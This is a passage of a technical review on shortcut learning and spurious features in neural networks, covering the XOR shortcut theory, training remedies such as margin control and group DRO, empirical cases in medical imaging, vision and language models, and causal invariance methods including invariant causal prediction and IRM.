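*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) examines whether a nonlinear network would learn the stable feature if it trained for long enough on fresh data. It analyses one task from start to finish.

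Each input consists of d values, all 1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is 1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match. This is the exclusive-or function, or XOR. Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label on its own, so no linear model can learn it. The third value, x₃, is the spurious feature. It agrees with the label except in a fraction ε of examples, the counterexamples. The remaining values are noise. The network has one hidden layer and sees a new batch of examples at every step, so it cannot memorise any. Training passes through three phases:

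1. **Alignment.** Each hidden unit has an input weight on x₃ and an output weight, which may start with opposite signs. Within a very short time the signs match in every unit.
2. **Rapid growth.** The weights on x₃ grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but the push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow x₃ almost entirely.
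3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. The network now classifies ordinary examples confidently, so their influence shrinks. The weights on x₃ grow more slowly, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on counterexamples. This holds after about as many steps as a network would need to learn XOR if x₃ were absent.

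The proof requires counterexamples to be vanishingly rare, because ε has to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. No fixed percentage meets this condition. Only the suppression phase depends on it. In that phase, the weights on x₃ grow in proportion to

1 − ε − 1/(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the typical size of the margins. This expression reaches zero at m = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 if 10% of examples are counterexamples. Past that point, errors on the counterexamples outweigh the remaining gains on ordinary examples, the weights on x₃ shrink, and the suppression eases.

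LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network then learns XOR. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough constant ε, several hidden units picked up the XOR signal after about 500 steps, while others continued to respond to x₃. Similar networks eventually classified both ordinary examples and counterexamples perfectly.

They also analyse an idealised network with a single hidden unit, in which the XOR weight overtakes the weight on x₃ after a time

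ln(√g / w₀) / (2ε(1 − ε)g), where g = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

and w₀ is the initial size of the XOR weight. With w₀ = 0.001, this gives about 18 units of time if 10% of examples are counterexamples, 84 if 1% are, and 570 if 0.1% are. These figures show a trend and are not forecasts for full networks. In one simulation with 10% counterexamples, the XOR weights stayed small throughout the run.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found similar results with harder functions in *Complexity Matters*. They trained networks on tasks where the stable feature depended on more inputs than the spurious one. Even when the two features agreed in 99% of examples, the network eventually learned the stable feature perfectly, given unlimited fresh data. By their calculation, once a network has learned the spurious feature, the gradient for the stable one falls to 4ε(1 − ε) of its normal size, where ε is the fraction of examples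 in which the features disagree. That is 36% of normal when they disagree in 10% of examples, and about 4% when they disagree in 1%.

When these small networks keep seeing new counterexamples, a redundant spurious feature mainly delays learning. But real training sets are finite, and a network can memorise the counterexamples before it learns the stable feature. When Qiu and colleagues limited the data, the slower learning led to worse final performance.

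### Remedies that change the training

Several methods reduce reliance on spurious features without using a causal model. Researchers usually compare them by worst-group accuracy. They group the test data by label and spurious feature, so that waterbirds on land form one group, and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Only some of the methods need group labels, which record each example's spurious feature as well as its target.

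Margin control changes the loss to penalise very large margins. One version adds a penalty proportional to f(x)², which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced as spectral decoupling. This penalty pushes margins towards equality. Relying on a spurious feature makes them unequal, because it raises the margins of ordinary examples and lowers those of counterexamples. Puli and colleagues prove that in their simulation, with more examples than inputs, a linear model with exactly equal margins puts all its weight on the stable feature.

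Margin control needs no group labels for training, but group labels in the validation data make it easier to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty. Puli and colleagues tested it with and without these validation labels on the bird photographs, the celebrity photographs and a set of online comments. The task for the celebrity photographs is to predict hair colour, and the spurious feature is gender. For the comments, the task is to detect toxicity, and the spurious feature is the mention of demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs, first with group labels in validation and then without.

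| Method | Birds | Hair colour | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Margin control, penalty on f(x)² | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, assuming that these are mostly counterexamples. Without group labels for tuning, it did worse than ERM on two of the three data sets. Qiu and colleagues explain that the method can fail when a network learns the stable and spurious features at the same time, because its early mistakes then do not identify the counterexamples. On two data sets of this kind, the overlap between the examples the method picked and the true counterexamples stayed below half, and worst-group accuracy did not improve.

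Fazla and Hashemi also avoid group labels, but they change the data. They train one network to learn the spurious feature and a second to learn what the first missed, then use the losses of both to choose which examples to train on. On the bird photographs, ordinary training on the chosen examples, 10% of the data, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

If every training example has a group label, one can give rare groups more weight in the average loss. But if the model can fit the data perfectly, reweighting does not change the solution that training approaches, because the max-margin conditions depend on which examples are present, not on their weights. Discarding examples from the large groups does change the solution, but, as Puli and colleagues note, the smaller data set makes overfitting more likely.

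Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over f: max over groups g of R̂_g(f)

where R̂_g is the average loss on group g. Pezeshki and colleagues compared it with other methods on the hair-colour task, where the rarest group, blond men, makes up 0.85% of the training data. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 83.2% for a version of spectral decoupling and 40.4% for ERM. Average accuracy was 91.8%, 91.6% and 94.6%, so both remedies gave up some accuracy on the common groups.

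The ERM figure of 40.4% is far below the 72.8% that Puli and colleagues report for the same task. They found that changing only the learning rate and the penalty on large weights could move ERM's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Part of a remedy's apparent benefit may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline.

Whoever supplies group labels has also already decided which feature is spurious, a question that Colored MNIST leaves open. Margin control works without this information and is best suited to tasks where a stable feature determines the label. Spectral decoupling reached 68.4% on the Colored MNIST test, but Pezeshki and colleagues had used the test environment to tune both it and the methods they compared it with.

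### Whether the stable feature is absent or underweighted

A network that relies on a shortcut may never have learned the stable feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight. Last-layer retraining depends on the second possibility. It refits only the final layer, using data where all the groups are equally common. Only this refitting data needs group labels, and Qiu and colleagues found that a small amount of this labelled data gave the largest gain.

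In their networks, separate sets of hidden units responded to the stable and spurious features. Retraining the last layer improved accuracy mainly by reducing the weights on the units that responded to the spurious feature, but it left those units in place. Spectral decoupling also leaves the spurious feature in the network. On Colored MNIST images with the digits removed, a network trained this way still predicted from colour, but when a digit was present, its shape usually outweighed colour.

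Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how many of the extra errors caused by a spurious feature come from the last layer. They trained image networks on data in which the feature almost always matched the label, and on clean data in which it was uninformative. They also trained last layers on clean data while the layers below learned from the spurious data. Across three data sets and four network designs, training the last layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors.

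On the bird photographs, for example, one network misclassified 2.1% of clean test images after clean training and 18.2% after training with misleading backgrounds. A clean last layer would remove 67% of the difference, leaving an error rate of about 7.4%. Most of the remaining damage was in the layers just before the last, where the network had lost some information about the birds. The spurious feature was spread over many earlier layers.

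These networks were already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they probably had useful features for recognising birds before training on images with misleading backgrounds. The XOR network starts from random weights. Under the conditions of LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, its XOR weights stay close to their initial size, so a new last layer would have very little useful signal.

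## Evidence that trained models rely on shortcuts

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the spurious feature themselves. When a model has learned from ordinary data, they first have to work out which features it uses. High accuracy on a test set split at random from the same data does not show which ones, because a shortcut works as well there as it did in training.

### How to detect reliance on a feature

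One test is to run the model in a new environment, such as another hospital. A drop in accuracy suggests that something the model relied on has changed, but doesn't show what, since the second hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and less careful labels. The second hospital's data may also be harder to classify accurately for any model. If a classifier is 95% accurate at the first hospital and 80% at the second, but one trained at the second hospital reaches only 82% there, most of the drop probably comes from harder cases or worse labels. The test can also miss a shortcut if the spurious correlation holds at both hospitals.

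Another method is to edit one feature and leave the rest of the input alone. If the output changes, the model is not counterfactually invariant to that feature. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) applied this method to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The model's top prediction for a photograph of a cat was "tabby cat", with a probability of 71.1%. When the researchers kept the cat's shape but gave it the texture of elephant skin, the top prediction became "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. This method can test only features that somebody already suspects. The edits also produce unnatural images, and the output may change because the images are unnatural rather than because of the edited feature.

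A researcher can also remove the real signal and check whether the model still predicts accurately. If a network still detects pneumonia in X-rays with the lungs blacked out, the rest of the image must contain information about the diagnosis that the network can use. However, it may not use that information when the lungs are visible. One of the Colored MNIST networks described earlier predicted from colour when the image contained no digit, but usually predicted from shape when a digit was present.

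### Animals and chest X-rays

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network on photographs of wild animals taken by motion-triggered cameras at ten locations. They then tested it on images from other days at the same locations and from nine new locations. It misclassified 19% of the images from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones. With images cropped to the animal, the error rates were 8% and 20%. Cropping removes most of the background, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so something besides the background had probably changed too.

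*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) came closer to isolating the shortcut. The study used about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one hospital and 1.2% of those from another. The researchers trained a network on images from both and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from the third institution. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the new images from the first two hospitals, and a network could identify the hospital from an image more than 99.9% of the time.

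Zech and colleagues then resampled the training data, changing only the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at the third institution as at the original two. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the network did better at the original two but not at the third. This is stronger evidence than the drop in AUC alone, because they changed the correlation and kept the hospitals the same.

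In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as the text markers that distinguish the patient's left side from the right. The positive and negative X-rays in the training data came from different collections.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

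Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's actions from recordings. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the recordings show the dashboard, a model can learn to predict braking from the light instead of from a pedestrian in the road. But the light is an effect of braking, so when the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes. A model that brakes only when the light is on will therefore never brake.

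An imitation model that receives its previous action as input can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a recording logs a driver's choice ten times a second for 100 seconds, during which the driver brakes once and later releases the brake. Repeating the previous action would correctly predict 998 of the 1,000 choices but miss the two where the driver reacted to the road.

De Haan and colleagues, who used the brake light as an illustration, also ran experiments in which they displayed the expert's previous action on the screen of several Atari games. Imitators trained on these screens played worse than those trained on the original screens, even though they had strictly more information. The researchers also cite a driving study in which a model that saw past frames predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but had about twice as many collisions.

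Error on held-out recordings would not reveal this problem, because the expert produced those recordings too. More recordings from the same expert would not remove it. De Haan and colleagues propose training one policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then choosing the subset by letting the policy act or by asking the expert what to do in a few selected situations. Both options supply evidence that the recordings lack about what happens when the imitator is in control.

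### Medical images that reveal the scanner

More recent work suggests that a network can recognise the individual machine that produced an image, as well as the hospital. Photoacoustic imaging shines light into tissue and detects the resulting ultrasound to show blood vessels. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes an analysis of images from four such devices, taken during two studies of peripheral artery disease. Networks identified the source device with 100% accuracy, and even devices of the same model left distinct traces. Buying identical equipment for every clinic may therefore not remove the cue.

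A model's ability to recognise the device shows only that the image contains information about it, not that a disease classifier would use that information. To test this, the researchers varied how strongly the device correlated with the patients' health in the training data. When the two were correlated, the classifiers used the device's trace as a shortcut. Yesil's further claim that the accuracy of such models inevitably collapses at other clinics goes beyond what four devices and two groups of patients can establish, since the size of the drop also depends on how much a classifier has learned about the disease.

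Other medical shortcuts come from what clinicians do before taking an image. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a system that had learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives when the markings were present. Like the antibiotics that predicted sepsis, the markings probably reflect a doctor's suspicion, so they are least useful when no doctor has examined the lesion yet.

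The same article describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that examines data sets before anyone trains a model on them. It looks for attributes that help predict the label and can be detected in the input. In a set of medical images, the highest-risk attributes were image height, image width and year of collection. In a set of health records, clinical specialty ranked above the patient's sex or race for several tasks. An audit can suggest features that few people would think to test, such as image height, but it cannot show that a particular model relies on them.

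### Texture and shape in vision networks

In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested people and more than 200 neural networks on 240 images from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some images were solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, without an outline. Others were filled with many small copies of objects, which preserved the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and they consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

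Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the researchers' leading explanation is training on large passive data sets, where texture and label occur together so reliably that networks come to depend on texture. The silhouette test supports this only indirectly. Solid black silhouettes are rare in photograph collections, so a network might use shape in ordinary photographs and still fail on them. The results show that networks lack an ability that people have, but not that they ignore shape when texture is also present.

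*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) used a different method and found little preference for texture. The researchers suppressed one feature at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They cut each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and smoothed surfaces with a filter to suppress texture. A ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy when overall shape was disrupted and 80% when texture was suppressed.

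This result is compatible with a network classifying a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Suppose a network adds up evidence, with texture contributing 1.1 points to a category and shape contributing 1.0. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both cues support "cat", and either would be enough alone. If the cat has elephant skin, "elephant" scores 1.1 and "cat" scores 1.0, so the network chooses "elephant". Tests that put two cues in conflict show which one is stronger, even if the difference is slight, whereas suppressing a cue shows how much the network depends on it. Suppression is often more relevant for predicting failures in use, because such conflicts are rare in real photographs. However, it can be incomplete, since a smoothed image may keep some texture and an image cut into shuffled pieces keeps the shapes inside each piece.

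Results also differ between studies that set the cues against each other. The usual measure is shape bias, the share of decisions that follow shape among those that follow either shape or texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives a typical range of 0.2 to 0.4 for neural networks. But in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks had a shape bias of about 0.56, following shape in 35% of trials and texture in 27%. They recognised neither in the remaining 38%. People in that study identified the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%, but their task was easier in one respect, because the researchers told them which of the two to report.

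### Language models that answer from sentence structure

Shortcuts in text can be harder to see than rulers or skin markings. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) examines whether language models associate a subject area with a grammatical pattern. In its opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with a similar sequence of parts of speech.

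That answer alone does not show that the model relies on grammar, because it may have memorised that Paris goes with France. To separate the two explanations, Shaib and colleagues built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each subject area had its own grammatical pattern. The sentences were deliberately vague, stating for instance that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another, so the words gave little hint of the subject area. The researchers trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on these examples. They then tested whether the models could complete a pair of names when the sentence used the usual pattern for its subject area and when it used a pattern from another area.

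A model that had memorised the pairs would do well with either pattern, while one that relied on particular words would fail when antonyms replaced them. The table shows how often the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, answered correctly.

| Wording of the prompt | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
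| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their antonyms barely changed accuracy, while using a pattern from another subject area cut it by more than half. The model was evidently using the pattern, but the pattern alone was not enough, because the model answered correctly only 13% of the time when random words filled the right grammatical slots. The nonsense question about Paris is therefore a striking example but not a typical one. The researchers also planted the correlation and made it perfect, so the experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut, but not how often they learn it from ordinary text.

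Shaib and colleagues tested models that other organisations had trained, using FlanV2, a public collection of tasks written with a fixed set of templates. For each example, they separated the templates that a model answered correctly from those it got wrong, then replaced some of the words with synonyms. On a task that asks for the sentiment of a tweet, OLMo-2-7B was right 85% of the time with templates it had originally answered correctly and 48% of the time with the others. GPT-4o was right 69% and 36% of the time.

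These results are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Some gap is to be expected whatever its cause, because the researchers sorted the templates by the model's own successes. If a model gets a template wrong, it will often still get it wrong after a word or two has changed, even if grammar isn't the reason. Shaib and colleagues describe the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, since they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. On a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 4 scored 84% and 81%, a result they attribute to memorisation.

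### Larger and more varied training data

The OLMo-2 experiment also compared models of three sizes. With the usual grammatical pattern for the subject area, accuracy on paraphrases rose from 53% in the smallest model, with one billion parameters, to 84% in the largest. But switching to another area's pattern, with the same words as in training, lowered accuracy about as much in the largest model (54 percentage points) as in the smallest (51). All three models learned from the same examples, in which pattern and subject always matched, so the larger ones had no additional evidence that the match was accidental.

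Larger data sets might supply such evidence. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of 52 vision models, in which those trained on the most data made the most human-like errors. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, recent models matched or exceeded human accuracy and outperformed convolutional networks. These recent models included several vision transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of an image, and CoCa, which learned from captioned images.

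*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used a test that is harder to pass using texture alone. Each pair of images is made from the same pieces, arranged to depict a different object in each image. A model that relied only on the pieces would give both images the same label. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which were trained on very large image collections, were among the best of the 86 models tested.

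None of these comparisons isolates the effect of data, because models with more training data usually also have newer designs and different training objectives, any of which could account for the improvement. Human-like errors don't prove that a model has learned good features either, because people also use shortcuts.

Experiments that change the data but keep the network the same are more informative. The 2018 study of texture retrained a ResNet-50 on images whose textures had been replaced with those of random paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. The network then relied mainly on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet* altered training images to imitate the way human vision develops from infancy. One version came close to the human level of shape bias with a modest loss of accuracy. The experiments used data sets of 0.28 million and 1.5 million images,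 which are small by current standards, but the paper reports that without this change the preference for texture persists whatever the size of the data set.

Retraining on altered images changed which cue ResNet-50, a purely feed-forward convolutional network, preferred. This counts against *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), which argues that texture bias in such networks comes from their architecture and that more data or altered images will not fix it. The architecture may still limit how well the network can combine distant parts of a shape, but that is a different question from whether it prefers texture when both cues are available.

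More training data helps against a shortcut only if it weakens the spurious correlation. A few thousand photographs of cows on beaches might weaken the correlation between cows and grass, but ten million more of cows on grass would not. Adding data from new environments can even create a shortcut. In the chest X-ray study, recognising the hospital would not have helped a network trained on images from only one. Pooling images from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates made the hospital a useful predictor of pneumonia.

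### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, learn from far more varied data than the networks in most of these studies, but those tested in early 2025 still had trouble matching simple shapes. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models had to find the picture that contained the same shape as a reference picture. When both the texture and the orientation of a flat shape changed, every model scored below 80%, while people scored nearly 100%.

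University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes a similar weakness on tests designed for people with impaired vision. The models recognised real-world objects but struggled with seemingly simpler tasks, such as identifying geometric shapes or separating overlapping ones. Katherine Storrs, one of the researchers, suggests that training data include many named objects but few captions describing the exact size, shape and position of lines. If so, the models lack a skill that training didn't require, which is different from using a shortcut, where a model performs well in training by relying on the wrong feature.

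Repeated tries can reveal errors that a single score doesn't show, but inconsistency alone does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly on all five of five tries. A model that slipped at random on 3% of its attempts, whatever the question, would also get a question right all five times with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86%. If the model used a shortcut, its errors would instead cluster in variants of the questions that changed one particular feature, such as the background or the order of the options, and would recur each time the model saw those variants. Detecting this pattern requires variants that change one feature at a time and enough tries on each to distinguish systematic errors from random ones.

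## Why a causal predictor can survive a change of environment

A causal predictor uses only the direct causes of the target, so it usually gives up some accuracy on the training distribution. In the earlier toxin example, predicting illness from exposure alone had five times the mean squared error of predicting it from exposure and a blood test. The argument for accepting that loss is that the causal predictor may stay accurate when the environment changes.

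### The invariance principle

As long as nobody intervenes on the target Y itself, the rule that produces Y from its direct causes stays the same, however much the other variables change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, write this as an assumption about every environment e:

Yᵉ = g(direct causesᵉ, εᵉ)

The function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the direct causes. P(Y | direct causes) is therefore the same in every environment, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Earlier writers called this property autonomy or modularity.

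The principle holds for the complete set of direct causes but not necessarily for part of it. Suppose age also affects how ill people become, and one clinic has older patients than another. The severity of illness at a given exposure will differ between the clinics, even though no mechanism has changed. Predictions from indirect causes can also fail. A factory's emissions may predict illness well until people start wearing masks, which changes how emissions affect exposure.

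### The lowest worst-case error

Invariance leads to a guarantee about the worst case. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider a set S of inputs for which P(Y | X_S) is the same in training and in use. Let 𝒫 be the set of all distributions that share this conditional distribution. The theorem says that the predictor f*(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S], which ignores all inputs outside S, solves

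minimise over f: max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

An opponent who picks the test distribution can take any P in 𝒫, keep X_S and Y as they are, and replace all other inputs with unrelated noise. The result still belongs to 𝒫. The other inputs now carry no information about Y, so no predictor can beat f*. The error of f* is the same as under P because f* does not use those inputs. Therefore, for every P in 𝒫, there is a distribution in 𝒫 under which every other predictor's error is at least as large as the error of f* under P.

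The laboratory mix-up in the toxin example was a shift of this kind, and it harmed only the predictor that used the blood test.

When S is the set of direct causes, the theorem supports the causal predictor, but only under strong assumptions, one of which is that the mechanism of Y does not change. Researchers can test whether P(Y | X_S) is the same across the training environments, but not whether it will be the same in an unseen one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing useful can be proved about unseen environments without an assumption like this.

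Another assumption is that the data include all the direct causes. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, relax it by allowing a hidden variable H that affects both the inputs and the target:

Y = f(X) + noise that depends on H

Here an intervention on X can change P(Y | X), because X may no longer carry the same information about H. The causal function f still has the lowest worst-case error if at least one of the possible interventions makes X independent of H, as randomising X would. But H makes f harder to learn. For example, passive data generally do not determine f when there is a single input, a linear effect and Gaussian noise.

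The guarantee also depends on the shifts being severe. Suppose the noise in the blood test had variance 1 in training and its variance can rise to at most V. The linear predictor with the lowest worst-case error then gives the blood test a weight of 4/(4 + V) and exposure the rest, and its worst-case error is 4V/(4 + V). If V is 12, the weight is 0.25 and the worst-case error is 3, compared with 4 for the causal predictor. The weight approaches zero only as V grows without limit. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, the causal function is the unique best choice if interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

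A predictor designed for bounded shifts can perform poorly when the shifts exceed the bound. The one designed for V = 12 does worse than the causal predictor once the noise variance exceeds 28. Christiansen and colleagues therefore recommend departing from the causal function only if there is reason to believe that the shifts will not be much larger than expected.

Invariance also doesn't help with values of the causes that never occurred in training. If every patient's exposure was between 0 and 10, two functions could give the same values on all the data but different values at an exposure of 50. Christiansen and colleagues show that generalising to such exposures requires an assumption about the shape of the function, for instance that it continues in a straight line. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the whole relation is linear.

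Invariant predictors can have lower error on average as well as in the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model in which one input is γY plus noise, and γ varies at random from one environment to the next. If γ averages zero, the invariant predictor has a lower average error in new environments than a regression on the pooled data. If γ has a nonzero average, so that the input's correlation with Y usually has the same sign, the invariant predictor has the lower average error only when γ varies enough.

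### Invariant causal prediction

These results assume that somebody knows which inputs are the direct causes. Peters and colleagues reverse the reasoning and use invariance to look for them. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from at least two environments and has three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, fit a regression of Y on that subset.
2. Test whether the regression is the same in every environment, for instance by comparing the mean and variance of its errors. Reject the subset if they differ significantly.
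3. Report the inputs that appear in every subset that passed.

Suppose that clinic A has the original toxin data. At clinic B, exposure varies more (variance 12 instead of 4) and the laboratory is less precise (noise variance 4 instead of 1). With unlimited data, the four possible regressions would give these results:

| Inputs used | Weights at A | Error at A | Weights at B | Error at B | Passes? |
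|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 | – | 16 | No |
| Exposure | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Blood test | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 3.2 | No |
| Both | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | No |

Only exposure passes, so the method reports it as a cause. The method needs no information about what differed between the clinics, but it assumes that nothing changed the mechanism of the illness.

Peters and colleagues also applied the idea to data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied significantly more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first one's activity.

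If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every input the method reports is a direct cause. This is because the method can report a false cause only if the test rejected the set of actual direct causes.

This caution means the method may report no inputs. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty set always passes, and therefore no input appears in every subset that passed. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* that the method often reports no inputs in practice. They instead calculate how probable each subset is given the data, which lets them report likely invariant inputs where the original method reports none.

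The number of subsets is another obstacle. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, and Wu and colleagues analyse a gene data set with 6,169 inputs. They use an approximation that avoids checking every subset.

### Which sets of inputs are invariant

Other sets besides the direct causes can be invariant. If a patient's shoe size were unrelated to the illness, adding it to exposure would not change the regression in either clinic. Patel (2026) describes all the invariant sets in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*. If no environment changes the mechanism of Y, and the environments differ in the right ways, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all of Y's direct causes and none of Y's descendants (its effects, their effects and so on). The direct causes are therefore the unique smallest invariant set.

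Patel separates two conditions that researchers often group together as diversity of environments. Parent activation means that leaving out any direct cause of the target makes the prediction rule differ between environments. Descendant activation means that including any descendant of the target makes the rule differ.

The toxin example shows what goes wrong when one of them is missing. If the clinics differed only in the precision of their laboratories, the severity of illness would have variance 8 at both, so the empty set would pass the test and invariant causal prediction would report nothing. If they differed only in how much exposure varied, the regression on both inputs would pass, because it would have weights 0.2 and 0.8 and error 0.8 at both clinics. Invariant causal prediction would still correctly report exposure, because exposure would be in every set that passed. But anyone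 who chose the most accurate invariant set would include the blood test and be vulnerable to a later laboratory mix-up.

Parent activation can fail even if every cause varies. For instance, if one cause pushes the illness to its maximum severity, changes in the other causes no longer affect it.

In simulations with eight inputs, all of Patel's predictions about which sets would pass were correct. But two natural test designs rejected truly invariant sets 49.3% and 100% of the time, when they should have done so 5% of the time. The guarantee of invariant causal prediction does not apply with such tests, because it depends on the true set usually passing. The test Patel finally chose did better but still rejected invariant sets too often.

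### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching through subsets makes sense when the inputs are exposure and blood tests, but no single pixel is a cause or an effect of anything interesting. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead learns a representation Φ of the input, such as the output of a neural network's hidden layers. The aim is a representation for which the same final classifier w is the best choice in every training environment:

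minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture, and 90% of those photographed in another. The best way to use the background then differs between the two countries, so a representation that included the background would violate the constraint. A representation of the animal's shape could satisfy it.

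Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment each time Φ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They let Φ produce the prediction itself, multiply it by a number w, and measure whether the risk in each environment would fall if w moved away from 1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

If the derivative is zero in every environment, scaling the predictions up or down would not improve them in any environment. The setting λ determines how much weight this condition gets relative to accuracy, and λ = 0 gives empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

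For squared error, the derivative is 2E[Φ(Φ − Y)]. The predictor that is best at clinic A, with weights 0.2 and 0.8, has a derivative of zero there but 3.84 at clinic B, where the blood test is less reliable. Its penalty is therefore about 14.7 before multiplying by λ. The causal predictor has a derivative of zero at both clinics. The only other linear predictor with no penalty always predicts zero, and its error is higher.

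A simpler idea is to minimise the error in the worst training environment, as group DRO does for groups of examples. In the toxin example, this would give the weights that are best at clinic B (0.5 and 0.5), which still rely heavily on the blood test. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a solution found this way is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. The method therefore has the same weakness as ERM when the spurious feature is informative in every training environment.

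Risk extrapolation looks for equal risks instead of a shared best classifier. The simpler of the two versions in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

minimise over f: Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f))

The causal predictor has an error of 4 at both clinics, so its penalty is zero. The predictor that is best at clinic A has errors of 0.8 and 2.72, so its penalty is positive. The other version of the method minimises the worst risk over mixtures of the training environments. Some weights in these mixtures may be negative, so they cover a wider range of conditions than the data.

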